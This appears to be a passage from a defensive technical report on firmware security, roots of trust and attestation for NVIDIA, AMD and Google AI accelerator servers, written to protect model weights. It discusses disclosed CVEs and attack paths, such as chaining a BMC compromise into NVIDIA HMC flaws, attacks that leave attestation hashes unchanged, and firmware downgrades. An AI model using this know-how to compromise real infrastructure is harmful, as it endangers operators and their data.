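Intel Trust Authority can verify a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs together, but by default it relies on NVIDIA's NRAS to check the GPUs (Intel, 2026). It checks the Intel CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, which returns a signed verdict. Intel Trust Authority then verifies that signature and includes the verdict in its own signed result.

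If the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is unavailable, Intel issues no result. The nonce may also expire during a long delay, so Intel recommends that customers program their software to retry. Customers without an NVIDIA access key get no guarantee of availability, and NVIDIA may limit their requests. Each request covers at most eight GPUs, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need at least 1,250 requests after a full restart.

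Intel can instead use a local verifier, which compares the GPU's measurements without calling NRAS but still gets the reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA. "Local" seems to mean that the verifier runs as part of Intel's service, so a customer would still depend on Intel's servers. The local verifier removes the risk of an NRAS outage or a false verdict from NRAS, but it does not independently assess whether NVIDIA's firmware is safe.

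An isolated site would have to run its own verifier and handle expiry dates itself. In Intel's sample result for a Blackwell GPU, the GPU's identity certificates are valid until 9999, but the certificates for its two reference files expire in October and December 2027. After those dates, the site would need new files or would have to choose to accept expired certificates.

### Should NVIDIA hold the keys?

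Leaving the signing keys with NVIDIA has practical advantages. If NVIDIA is the only signer, customers know who is responsible for a bad release. They also do not have to protect a signing key themselves. Many companies would store one less carefully than a chip manufacturer does, and a company that lost the only key its devices accepted could never update them again.

Security fixes are also simpler. Every customer receives the same release with the same hash, so they can all use one reference file, and an unusual hash stands out. If owners built their own firmware, they would have to port NVIDIA's fixes themselves, and some would do it late.

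A single stolen signing key could affect every customer at once. A government could also order NVIDIA to sign a malicious release for one target. Secure boot would accept the release, and attestation would pass if NVIDIA also signed a matching reference file. The victim might detect the attack by comparing its firmware hash with those other customers received, but only if customers share their hashes.

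Owners also cannot fix a firmware flaw or remove a function they consider dangerous without NVIDIA. Most of the firmware is closed source, so they cannot audit it by reading the code. An outside auditor could read it under contract, but owners would need evidence that the release they installed was built from the audited code.

Requiring a second signature from the owner would address the risks of theft and compulsion while keeping most of the advantages. NVIDIA would still write and sign each fix, but the owner would have to approve it before any machine could run it. However, the owner could lose the approval key, and would still be unable to judge closed code. Google holds the keys for the Titan chips in its own servers, but few companies have the engineering staff to do the same.

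### What Lapsus$ stole

In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal data from NVIDIA. The group claimed to have 1 TB and initially published 20 GB, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. The published files included two code-signing certificates for Windows drivers and programs. The private keys must have leaked with them, because nobody can sign software with a certificate alone.

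Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* identifies VeriSign as the issuer of the two stolen certificates. One was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018, so both had expired years before the theft. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them. The examples in Lowyat's *hackers now signing malware with stolen nvidia certificates* include Mimikatz, which steals passwords, and Cobalt Strike, which attackers use to control machines remotely.

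The expiry dates gave little protection because Windows made an exception for older drivers. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* gives the cut-off as 29 July 2015. For certificates issued after that date, Windows required a trusted timestamp showing that the signature was made before the certificate expired. Both stolen certificates were presumably issued before the cut-off.

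These certificates had no role in GPU firmware, because a GPU or an ERoT checks signatures against keys that NVIDIA built into the hardware, not against VeriSign certificates for Windows. The reports on the leak do not identify any key for firmware, device identity or debug tokens. This suggests that no such key was stolen but does not prove it, since the group published only a small part of what it claimed to have.

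The theft still supports the argument against relying on a single company. NVIDIA failed to protect two signing keys, and criminals used them against people with no connection to the company. According to HotHardware, the stolen data also included proprietary source code. If any of it was firmware code, the thieves could search for flaws in code that NVIDIA's customers are not allowed to see.

A stolen firmware key would also be harder to deal with than a stolen driver-signing certificate. Sophos' *signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* reports that attackers signed one version of a malicious driver with a leaked NVIDIA certificate that has since been revoked. Microsoft can distribute such a revocation to Windows machines over the internet, but chips usually cannot look one up as they start. On the switch trays, owners would therefore have to update and revoke the key on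 each affected component.

### The dispute over H20 backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a Hopper GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, as well as claims by unnamed American experts that NVIDIA had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely.

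NVIDIA replied within a week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that any of its GPUs have such functions and argues against laws that would require them. NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. NVIDIA also argues that a remote shutdown function would give hackers a single point from which to attack many systems.

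The denial is plausible, because a deliberate backdoor would be commercially disastrous if anyone found it, and the regulator gave researchers nothing to test. But NVIDIA's attestation cannot show whether the denial is true, because every measurement would still match if NVIDIA had put a backdoor in its own firmware or in the chip's circuits.

NVIDIA's argument against single points of control also applies to its own signing keys, since anyone who controlled them could sign firmware that disabled a GPU. It applies less strongly because an owner normally has to install the firmware first, whereas a kill switch would work without the owner's consent.

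Certificate revocation comes closer to remote control. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's identity certificate, the GPU would keep running but fail online attestation. A customer whose software releases a model's decryption key only after successful attestation could then no longer load the model onto that GPU. Revocation would not affect customers who do not use attestation or who verify offline with stored data.

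The dispute soon affected sales. In August 2025, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In December 2025, NVIDIA described optional monitoring software that data-centre operators could install, and the press reported that it could help show which country a GPU was in. The software fits the distinction NVIDIA had drawn in August between hardware controls and software that users choose to run. But it would not have satisfied the Chinese regulator's stated concern, because an owner who declines the software still cannot inspect the closed firmware.

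## Flaws found in the HGX management controller

NVIDIA has disclosed two accidental flaws in the HGX management controller (HMC), the management computer on the GPU baseboard. Each lets someone with administrator rights on the server's BMC gain the same rights on the HMC. The HMC's external root of trust (ERoT) does not prevent this, because the attacker exploits NVIDIA's genuine, signed firmware.

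### The computer behind the BMC

The HMC is a small card that plugs into a connector on the GPU baseboard, according to Lenovo's *Install the HMC card*. In NVIDIA's *The OOB Collector Shell Script*, the HMC has a private network address inside the server, and an operator can collect the baseboard's logs by running a script on the BMC. NVIDIA's *NVDebug Runtime Examples* describes another method, where the BMC forwards a connection from an outside tool to the HMC.

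The GPU tray's sensor readings follow the same route as its firmware updates. On the DGX B300, operators request the readings from the BMC, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX H100 warns that restarting the BMC may also restart the HMC, which briefly delays readings from the baseboard.

In many HGX servers, the server maker supplies the BMC and NVIDIA supplies the HMC. This division creates a security boundary. A BMC administrator can ask the HMC for a temperature or request an update, but should not be able to run programs on it. NVIDIA seems to limit the BMC's control deliberately, since the B300 does not support three kinds of HMC reset "for security reasons", which NVIDIA does not explain.

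An attacker with administrator rights on the HMC has crossed that boundary. The attacker could probably falsify sensor readings, withhold attestation responses, or send components commands that the HMC would normally block. The HMC also switches some of the board's signals, as the GB300 fault involving the FPGA and its ERoT showed.

### Two nearly identical advisories

NVIDIA disclosed the first flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-0114, in March 2025. It affects the eight-GPU Hopper baseboard. NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025) lists its possible results as code execution, denial of service, privilege escalation, information disclosure and data tampering. NIST has not scored its severity, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) records a score of 8.1 out of 10, which counts as high. heise's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reported that no attacks were known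 at the time.

On 16 September, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced the second flaw, CVE-2025-23337, which affects the GB200, GB300 and B300. Its description in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) matches the Hopper one almost word for word, but its score is only 6.7 (medium). In the same record, CISA reported no known exploitation and rated the technical impact of a successful attack as "total".

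NVIDIA disclosed two further flaws in the same period, both in the GPU's VBIOS:

| Flaw | Location | Score | Affected releases | Fixed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | HMC, eight-GPU Hopper | 8.1 | 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 | 1.6.0 |
| CVE-2024-0141 | VBIOS, eight-GPU Hopper | 6.8 | 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 | 1.6.0 |
| CVE-2025-23337 | HMC, GB200, GB300 and B300 | 6.7 | GB200 1.2, GB300 0.8 (development), B300 0.6 | Probably 1.3 for GB200; others unconfirmed |
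| CVE-2025-23301 | VBIOS, Hopper and Blackwell | 4.2 | Hopper up to 1.7.1, Blackwell up to 1.2.0 | Later releases |

The Hopper versions in the first two rows come from the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025). The GB200 fix comes from *CVE-2025-23337*, an unofficial copy of NVIDIA's bulletin that gives the wrong severity score and lists B300 release 0.6 as both vulnerable and fixed. Because this copy is unreliable, operators of these systems should confirm the fixed version with NVIDIA. The low version numbers and the word "dev" suggest that the GB300 and B300 firmware was at an early stage when NVIDIA found the flaw.

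#### Why the scores differ

The two HMC scores differ mainly because of "scope", the part of the score that records whether an attacker can affect components beyond the vulnerable one. NVIDIA marked the scope as changed for the Hopper flaw and unchanged for the later one. With a changed scope, the later flaw would score 8.2, slightly more than the Hopper flaw, because NVIDIA rates its effect on confidentiality as high and the Hopper flaw's as low. An HMC administrator can probably affect other components on the baseboard, so the higher scores seem more accurate. Many companies repair high-severity flaws before medium ones, so the choice of scope can affect how soon they fix a flaw.

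GCVE's record also includes a May 2026 forecast of about a 0.02% chance of exploitation. Such forecasts draw on attacks across the whole internet, so they are much less useful for judging whether a well-resourced attacker would use the flaw against a particular AI developer.

#### A repeated mistake?

NVIDIA assigned both HMC flaws to the same weakness category, "Internal Asset Exposed to Unsafe Debug Access Level or State". The public records do not describe the mechanism, but the category suggests that the BMC could access a debugging function on the HMC that should have been closed.

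The Blackwell systems may have inherited the flaw from Hopper's HMC firmware, or NVIDIA's engineers may have made a similar mistake twice. If the flaw was the same, the Hopper advisory gave attackers a hint about the Blackwell systems six months before NVIDIA published its bulletin on them. NVIDIA credits outside researchers for finding many of its vulnerabilities but credits nobody for these two, so its own staff may have found them.

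Hopper operators can check the firmware inventory for builds affected by the first flaw. The vulnerable releases contain HMC builds whose names end in `rc57`, `rc59`, `rc63` or `rc67`. NVIDIA's July 2026 firmware for the DGX H100 includes build `rc83` in GPU-tray package 1.9.0.

### How an attacker might control the BMC

Both HMC flaws require administrator rights on the BMC, which lowers their scores. But an intruder may be able to get those rights through another flaw. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's Offensive Security Research team, working without source code, found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) and wrote nine working exploits.

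One of the flaws allowed an attacker to run code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware also lacked several standard protections that make such flaws harder to exploit. From the BMC, the team gained access to the server's main operating system without a password and confirmed that it could turn off UEFI Secure Boot. AMI received the team's reports so it could fix the flaws and coordinate updates with its customers.

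This research is relevant to NVIDIA's own machines. NVIDIA issued separate CVE numbers for the flaws so its affected customers could act quickly. The DGX B300's management commands also include AMI's name, which suggests the server's BMC uses AMI firmware, though not necessarily a vulnerable version.

A severity score covers one flaw at a time, so it does not reflect what an attacker can do by combining two. An intruder who took over an unpatched BMC through the flaw that needs no login could then use an HMC flaw to reach the GPU baseboard. An operator who treats the HMC flaw as minor because it requires administrator access is relying entirely on the BMC's security. NVIDIA recommends keeping BMCs on an isolated management network, installing their updates promptly and monitoring them for unexpected changes.

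The flaws that Binarly reported in Supermicro's BMCs in 2025 could make such access permanent, because they defeat the signature check on BMC firmware. Supermicro also builds HGX servers, in which NVIDIA's HMC is reached through Supermicro's BMC. On an affected model, an attacker who had installed a malicious BMC image could exploit an HMC flaw again after every restart. NVIDIA's ERoT on the GPU baseboard cannot prevent this, because it checks the HMC's firmware, not the BMC's.

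### Why the measurements still match

The HMC flaws are in firmware that NVIDIA wrote and signed, so it passes both secure boot and attestation. Suppose that an HMC runs the vulnerable release 1.5.0, and that the hash of its firmware is `a7c2`:

1. At power-on, the ERoT checks the firmware, finds NVIDIA's valid signature and lets the HMC start.
2. An intruder takes over the BMC and uses the flaw to become an administrator on the HMC. The intruder's program runs in the HMC's memory, and the firmware in flash does not change.
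3. The operator's verifier requests measurements with a fresh nonce. The ERoT returns `a7c2` with a valid signature.
4. The verifier compares `a7c2` with NVIDIA's reference file for release 1.5.0. They match, and the HMC passes.

Every part of the system worked as designed. The ERoT reported the firmware correctly, and the intruder did not have to forge anything. More frequent attestation would not help, because the hash stays the same throughout the attack.

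Attestation can help only against known flaws. Operators had no reason to reject HMC release 1.5.0 until NVIDIA disclosed this flaw. A verifier could then refuse any HMC that reported a release older than 1.6.0.

### What the root of trust still limits

The ERoT makes it much harder for an intruder to stay on the HMC permanently, because it should refuse to start altered firmware. According to NVIDIA, the switch trays have a similar check, in which the ERoT validates an update held in a staging area in flash before the update continues.

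Restarting the HMC should therefore remove a program that exists only in its memory. On the B300, where NVIDIA does not support some HMC resets, operators can probably remove it by power-cycling the whole server.

A restart may not remove everything, however, because an intruder could leave altered settings in the HMC's writable storage. NVIDIA advises resetting or erasing this storage after debugging a compute tray, which would also make sense after a break-in. The operator has to secure the BMC first, or the intruder can repeat the attack.

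#### Returning to a vulnerable release

Once the fuses advance, anti-rollback should stop an intruder from reinstalling a vulnerable HMC release. This is especially important for the HMC flaws, because the BMC administrator who can exploit them can also send firmware to the GPU tray.

It is unclear whether Hopper's HMC has this protection against release 1.5.0. NVIDIA's known issues for the DGX H100 mention only one limit on rollback, which concerns the PCIe retimers in the July 2026 release. On the DGX B300, the BMC normally installs only newer versions. This prevents accidental downgrades, but an intruder with administrator rights could override it with a single setting.

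A downgrade would at least leave visible signs. On the DGX H100, the intruder would have to rewrite the firmware of the whole GPU tray and then power-cycle the server, which would interrupt any training job. The HMC's version and measurements would also change, so an operator who compares them with the approved release after every restart would probably detect the downgrade. An attack on an HMC that nobody had updated would not cause these changes.

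### Bugs in the security firmware itself

Firmware that enforces security can also contain bugs, such as the VBIOS flaw CVE-2025-23301, which is in the same debugging category as the HMC flaws. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a misconfiguration that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access on Hopper and Blackwell systems. The only listed consequence is denial of service, and the score is calculated with no loss of confidentiality. Hopper operators who had installed release 1.6.0 to fix the HMC flaws still needed another update, because this flaw affects releases up to 1.7.1.

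A customer renting the GPU could exploit the other VBIOS flaw, CVE-2024-0141, without access to the BMC, causing a denial of service by writing to an unsupported location. For a cloud provider, this may be the more likely problem of the two fixed in release 1.6.0, since every customer already has the necessary access.

More serious examples come from the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer. In November 2025, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in it, all found by the company's Offensive Security Research team. At least five were in a component called SROOT, whose name suggests it is part of the machine's root of trust. According to heise's *Nvidia DGX Spark, NeMo*, the worst of them, CVE-2025-33187, was critical and could give attackers access to parts of the chip that should have been isolated. heise reported no known attacks.

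The other SROOT flaws include familiar programming errors. GCVE describes one, CVE-2025-33189, as an out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it. This can let an attacker run code. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists three low-severity SROOT flaws, two that could reveal information and one that could allow data tampering. A valid signature on SROOT would have confirmed that the code came from NVIDIA, but not that it was free of these errors.

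Researchers continued to find flaws in the Spark in 2026. NVIDIA credits Alex Matrosov, a firmware researcher who was on its product security team in 2021, with four reports published that August. All four concern the Spark:

| Flaw | Firmware | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47626 | System firmware | Out-of-bounds write | High (8.2) |
| CVE-2026-24262 | System firmware | Out-of-bounds write | High |
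| CVE-2026-24263 | System firmware | Use of an empty memory pointer | High |
| CVE-2026-24225 | Standalone MM | Out-of-bounds read | Medium |

*CVE-2026-47626* (2026), *CVE-2026-24262* (2026), and *CVE-2026-24263* (2026), all from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describe flaws that could lead to code execution by attackers who already have high privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24225* (2026) describes an error that could reveal information in standalone MM, an isolated part of the boot firmware that handles sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists Spark versions before 1.110.13 as vulnerable.

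These reports show that NVIDIA's security firmware can contain serious errors, but not that a B200 or GB200 has the same flaws, because the Spark uses a different Blackwell chip and different system firmware. The Spark is much easier for an independent researcher to buy and take apart than a rack of 72 GPUs, which may partly explain why there are fewer public reports about security firmware in NVIDIA's AI servers.

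## AMD Instinct accelerators and their baseboards

AMD's Instinct accelerators compete with NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. AMD advertises secure boot and attestation for the newer models, but publishes much less than NVIDIA about how these features work. The baseboard of the MI300X, an older model still in wide use, very probably has its own root of trust, because AMD issues separate root-of-trust firmware for it. AMD does not explain in its firmware notes which chip runs this firmware or what the firmware checks.

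### An eight-accelerator MI300X system

An MI300X server has the same basic layout as an HGX server. Eight accelerators, each on its own module, plug into a universal baseboard (UBB), an open design that server makers combine with their own motherboards. The standard design makes upgrades easier. For example, AMD designed the MI350X, the air-cooled version of the next generation, to fit systems built for the MI325X.

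AMD's tuning guide for the MI300X shows each accelerator on the board linked directly to the other seven. The board has no equivalent of NVIDIA's NVSwitch, so weights that move between accelerators do not pass through a separate switch chip whose firmware an attacker could replace.

The satellite management controller (SMC) has roughly the same function as NVIDIA's HMC. It runs software based on OpenBMC, answers Redfish requests, and reports the accelerators' errors and temperatures. These reports are not signed measurements, and they can be wrong. For example, AMD (2025) fixed a bug that attributed some errors to module 0 regardless of which accelerator had failed.

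Each accelerator also contains an AMD Secure Processor (ASP), a small processor for security functions. AMD delivers firmware for the accelerators and the board in one bundle. The release notes for May 2026, from AMD (2026), list eight components besides the version of the bundle itself or, in the case of "Remote Management", give only a name:

| Component | Probable role | New version between July 2025 and May 2026? |
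|---|---|---|
| ROT | Root of trust | Yes |
| IFWI | The accelerator's own boot firmware | Yes |
| SMC | Satellite management controller | Yes |
| VR | Voltage regulators | Yes |
| SMC FPGA and UBB FPGA | Programmable chips for the SMC and the baseboard | No |
| Retimer | Signal retimers | No |
| Remote Management | Not explained | No |

### What checks the firmware

The ROT entry is the best evidence for an external root of trust on the MI300X board. The name probably does not mean the secure processor inside each accelerator, since AMD would normally deliver that processor's firmware in the IFWI, but it could mean a part of the SMC instead of a separate chip. The ROT firmware went from version 0077 to 0079 in those ten months, so at least part of this root of trust is rewritable.

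The brochure for the MI350X accelerator (AMD) lists "Device Secure Boot" and "Secure Update & Recovery" without explaining them. In *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025), AMD security architect Nathan Nadarajah describes secure booting from power-on as a foundation of GPU security, but does not say which models have it. The MI300X very probably verifies its firmware too. Neither document gives the order of the checks, the signature algorithm, or whether fuses block old firmware releases.

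In a vulnerability report, AMD (2026) says that the "TEE SOC Driver", a program on the secure processor, mishandles a command named `DRV_SOC_CMD_ID_LOAD_GFX_IP_FW`. The command's name suggests that the secure processor loads firmware for the graphics engines, which would make it the natural place to check signatures. The MI300X has a driver of the same name, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0428* (2026).

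AMD almost certainly holds the signing keys itself, though it does not say so. It writes the firmware bundle, which server makers such as Supermicro test before passing on. In the July 2025 notes, AMD marks the ROT and SMC versions as "Production" but not the FPGA or retimer versions. This may mean AMD also has development builds of the ROT and SMC firmware, perhaps signed with different keys. AMD's public documents describe no way for an owner to add a key, so owners probably depend on AMD as much as HGX owners depend on NVIDIA.

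### Attestation and confidential computing, by generation

AMD has advertised more security features with each generation:

| Feature | MI300X | MI350 series | MI455X (MI400 series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Very probable, but not described | Advertised | Advertised |
| Attestation | Undocumented | DICE attestation advertised | DICE and runtime attestation advertised |
| SPDM | Undocumented | Undocumented | Advertised |
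| Public reference values | None known | None known | None known |
| Confidential computing on the accelerator | Undocumented | Undocumented | Advertised |
| Caliptra | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |

#### MI300X

The MI300X may support SPDM even though AMD does not document it. An Open Compute Project specification for managing accelerators covers universal baseboards and names SPDM as the standard for attestation. But the specification shows only what a compliant board should do, and AMD's release notes do not mention compliance.

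*OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, lists AMD among the first companies to prototype a public audit summary, which it did for the MI300X. Under OCP-SAFE, an independent reviewer examines where the firmware's code came from, how the company developed it and whether it contains vulnerabilities, then signs a short report. This could partly make up for closed source code. However, the post gives none of the findings, and an audit from 2023 would not cover firmware that AMD released in 2026.

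Following AMD's performance guide for the MI300X removes some protection on the host. The validated BIOS settings for servers with EPYC 9004 processors turn off memory encryption. The guide also recommends running the IOMMU, a circuit that can restrict which system memory a device may access, in pass-through mode. In that mode, malicious accelerator firmware could probably read much of the host's memory, including any copies of model weights stored there.

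#### MI350 series

The MI350X brochure advertises "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". It does not explain which chip holds the keys or how a verifier requests measurements, though SPDM would be the usual protocol.

For the MI350P, another member of the series, AMD offers "Confidential AI" in combination with EPYC processors and their SEV technology. This marketing is easy to misread because SEV protects memory on the CPU side, but not weights in the accelerator's own memory.

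#### MI400 series

The MI455X is the first Instinct accelerator for which AMD clearly advertises both SPDM and confidential computing. An AMD white paper describes an on-chip root of trust with SPDM support and a trusted execution environment with "Trusted I/O". Secure boot keeps untrusted firmware from running, though the paper attributes this partly to SPDM.

Trusted I/O needs support from both the CPU and the device. On the CPU side, AMD's SEV-TIO lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity and settings before sharing private memory with it. The device must support the TDISP standard. AMD's claim for the MI455X implies that it supports TDISP, but connecting an MI300X to an EPYC processor with SEV-TIO does not give the MI300X that support.

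The MI455X can also encrypt its links to other accelerators with AES-256-GCM. These links now run through switches, while the older boards connected accelerators directly. AMD's Helios rack design puts 72 accelerators in 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and one EPYC processor. Six switch trays, each with two Ethernet switches, connect the accelerators. Encryption would prevent a compromised switch from reading the weights that pass through it, but AMD describes it as optional, so operators need to confirm that it is on.

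Each switch tray also has its own Ryzen processor and boot drive. The white paper describes no root of trust for them. According to AMD, Helios is a reference design that its partners build and sell under their own brands, so whether these parts have a root of trust may vary by manufacturer.

AMD may also have changed where attestation happens. The MI350X brochure calls its DICE attestation "platform-level", whereas a feature list for Helios from AMD (2026) calls it "device-level". If AMD chose these words carefully, a chip on the MI350 board may attest for the accelerators, while each MI455X attests for itself. NVIDIA very probably made a similar change with its GB200 trays.

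There is little outside evidence about these features because they are so new. AMD launched the MI400 series in July 2026 and expected large Helios deployments in the second half of the year. In August, xpu.pub (2026) reported that the MI455X would ship to customers that quarter. The other model in the series, the MI430X, is due in 2027.

#### Caliptra

AMD co-founded Caliptra, an open design for an internal root of trust, and sits on its technical committee. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists GPUs among the design's intended devices. Neither that presentation nor AMD's MI455X white paper names an Instinct accelerator that contains Caliptra, so the "silicon root of trust" in the MI455X could be Caliptra or AMD's own design.

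### Flaws in the management controller and secure processor

In February 2025, AMD disclosed three flaws in the MI300X's satellite management controller in a bulletin numbered AMD-SB-6016. In all three, the controller fails to check Redfish commands properly. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) gives the details:

| Flaw | Severity | What the attacker sends | Result |
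|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-21936 | High | Several manipulated commands | Services such as OpenBMC crash and restart |
| CVE-2024-21927 | Medium | Commands with certain special characters | Services such as OpenBMC crash and restart |
| CVE-2024-21935 | Medium | Manipulated commands | The controller deletes files from its root directory |

Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-11122* (2025) rates CVE-2024-21927 at 5.0 out of 10 and lists it as exploitable over the network with low privileges. The three AMD flaws have less impact than NVIDIA's HMC flaws because none is known to let an attacker run code or read data. But an attacker could repeatedly interrupt the operator's monitoring of the accelerators by causing crashes.

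Supermicro lists firmware bundle 24.12 as the fix for its eight-accelerator server, but two vulnerability databases give earlier versions. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU104141 Input validation error in AMD Instinct MI300X* lists releases before 24.10 as vulnerable to CVE-2024-21927, and VulDB's *AMD Instinct MI300X prior BKC 24.08 Satellite Management Controller unexpected data type* lists releases before 24.08 as vulnerable to one of the controller's flaws. Installing 24.12 or later satisfies all three sources. AMD's revision history dates the first 24.12 release to August 2024, six months before the disclosure, though Supermicro was still testing affected products when it published its notice, so some of its customers may have received the fix later.

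A second bulletin from the same month lists a flaw in the secure processor. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6008, February 2025* (2025), weak access control could let a privileged attacker cause an out-of-bounds write, with a possible loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Supermicro rates the flaw medium and again gives bundle 24.12 as the fix. The attacker cannot control where the write lands, which makes the flaw harder to exploit. The flaw still matters because the secure processor probably helps decide which firmware the accelerator runs.

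AMD disclosed further flaws in May 2026. Lutra Security lists one in the driver for the MI300X's secure processor, with a severity score of only 1.8. AMD fixed it in version 6.3.1 of ROCm, its accelerator software, so operators cannot rely on the firmware bundle alone for security fixes.

AMD does not plan to fix another of the May flaws on the MI300X. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's incident response centre, describes an error in the remote management firmware that lets a privileged attacker read a limited area of memory. AMD's release notes are consistent with this decision. They show that the Remote Management component stayed at version 4.0.16 from July 2025 to May 2026. The flaw appears modest, but owners will have to limit privileged access for as long as they keep the hardware.

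### What an outside buyer can check

A buyer who relies on public documents can establish much more about an HGX system than about an Instinct one:

| Question | HGX | Instinct |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts have an external root of trust? | Listed for the H100, partly unclear for newer boards | One ROT component listed for the MI300X, with no explanation |
| How does the accelerator check its firmware? | Main steps public | Secure boot named as a feature |
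| How can a verifier request signed measurements? | Public software and instructions | No public instructions known |
| What values should it expect? | Signed files available for download | No public files known |
| Which releases fix known flaws? | Mostly public | Mostly public, with some conflicting version numbers |

The gaps in the Instinct column mainly reflect a lack of public documents, which does not prove that the features are missing. AMD may give large customers attestation guides and reference values under confidentiality agreements. AMD has published such material for other products. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation*, for example, lists ten measurable firmware components on AMD's MA35D, a card in the separate Alveo line. That list does not cover Instinct hardware, but it makes a company-wide policy of secrecy less likely.

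Without reference values, a buyer cannot tell from a signed measurement whether AMD released the firmware. Before ordering, a buyer should ask AMD for the reference values, a sample signed report and the certificate chain needed to verify it.

Owners can also test a machine they already have by sending the SMC the same `/redfish/v1/ComponentIntegrity` request that works on NVIDIA's switch trays. If the response lists the accelerators with SPDM, the feature exists even though it is undocumented. An empty list would be weaker evidence that the feature is absent, because the hardware might support SPDM without offering it through Redfish. If measurements are available, owners can compare them across boards, though this would miss a malicious change that all the boards share.

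## Google's TPU servers, Titan and Caliptra

Google designs its AI accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and has only recently begun to let customers install them in their own data centres. Its security hardware therefore mainly proves a server's state to Google's management systems, not to a buyer. The main component of that hardware is Titan, a security chip that Google mounts on its boards. Google also uses Caliptra, an open internal root of trust that it developed with AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

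### How Titan guards a processor

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes a low-power microcontroller with its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. Google designed the first version in 2014. Titan sits between a processor and the flash chip that holds the processor's boot firmware, much like the external roots of trust on NVIDIA's boards. When the server powers on, the following happens:

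1. Titan holds the processor in reset while code in Titan's own ROM starts.
2. Titan tests its memory, including the ROM, for tampering.
3. The ROM code checks the signature on Titan's firmware and mixes the firmware's identity into Titan's keys, in a similar way to DICE.
4. Titan's firmware starts and checks the signature on the contents of the processor's flash. Until this check succeeds, the processor cannot read the flash.
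5. Titan releases the reset signal and the processor boots.
6. The processor's firmware may start further software. It can measure each new image and send the result to Titan for monitoring.

Titan can read every byte of the boot firmware before the processor runs any of it, so Google knows what ran from the first instruction. Titan depends on the boot firmware to measure the later images in step 6 correctly. An attacker who exploits a bug in that firmware could falsify every measurement that follows.

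Titan also checks the signature on each firmware update and lets only authentic images into the flash, so an intruder who controls the operating system should not be able to install malicious boot firmware or make the server unbootable. If firmware becomes corrupted anyway, Google can often restore it. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, the main root of trust on a board stores backup firmware for critical devices and reaches the other roots of trust through separate wiring. Google's latest designs can rebuild a whole machine from one working Titan.

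### What Google documents for each TPU generation

Google says that Titan may protect a CPU, a BMC or a machine-learning accelerator, but its description of the chip does not name a TPU. The best evidence for a particular generation comes from Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which describes a service that uses TPUs to process sensitive requests from phones. Google extended Titanium, its overall hardware security architecture, to TPU hardware with the sixth generation, Trillium. A diagram of the service shows Titan as the basis of trust for the TPU platform, but does not show whether Titan protects the TPU's own firmware or only the server's.

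| TPU system | What Google has documented |
|---|---|
| Before Trillium | Titan can guard accelerators, with no generation named |
| Trillium (sixth generation) | Titanium covers the TPU hardware |
| Ironwood (seventh) | Titanium presumably continues, since Google says "starting with" Trillium |
| TPU 8t and 8i (eighth) | Detailed architecture, but no description of a root of trust |
| TPU 8tx (eighth) | Confidential computing, with few technical details |

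The eighth-generation entries reflect what Google chose to publish. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) covers the chips' memory, networks and Arm-based Axion host CPUs at length but doesn't mention boot security. The omission is weak evidence about the hardware, because the article is about performance.

Google announced the TPU 8tx in November 2026. AMD describes it as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). It combines the TPU 8t's accelerator chip with AMD EPYC processors instead of Google's own Axion chips. AMD says its SEV technology checks each TPU's identity and security configuration before giving the TPU direct access to protected memory (TechRadar, *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips, to secure*). Model weights stay encrypted in the host's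 memory and in transit.

That check closely resembles AMD's SEV-TIO, so the 8tx may well use it. The TPU side must then have a key to prove its identity. If the key is in the accelerator chip, the ordinary 8t probably has the same hardware, because the two systems share that chip. The key could instead be in a separate chip on the board.

EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) reports that Google intends the 8tx mainly for confidential inference and for smaller-scale training. Google's system for the largest training runs is the 8t, which connects up to 9,600 chips in one group.

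### Sealed credentials

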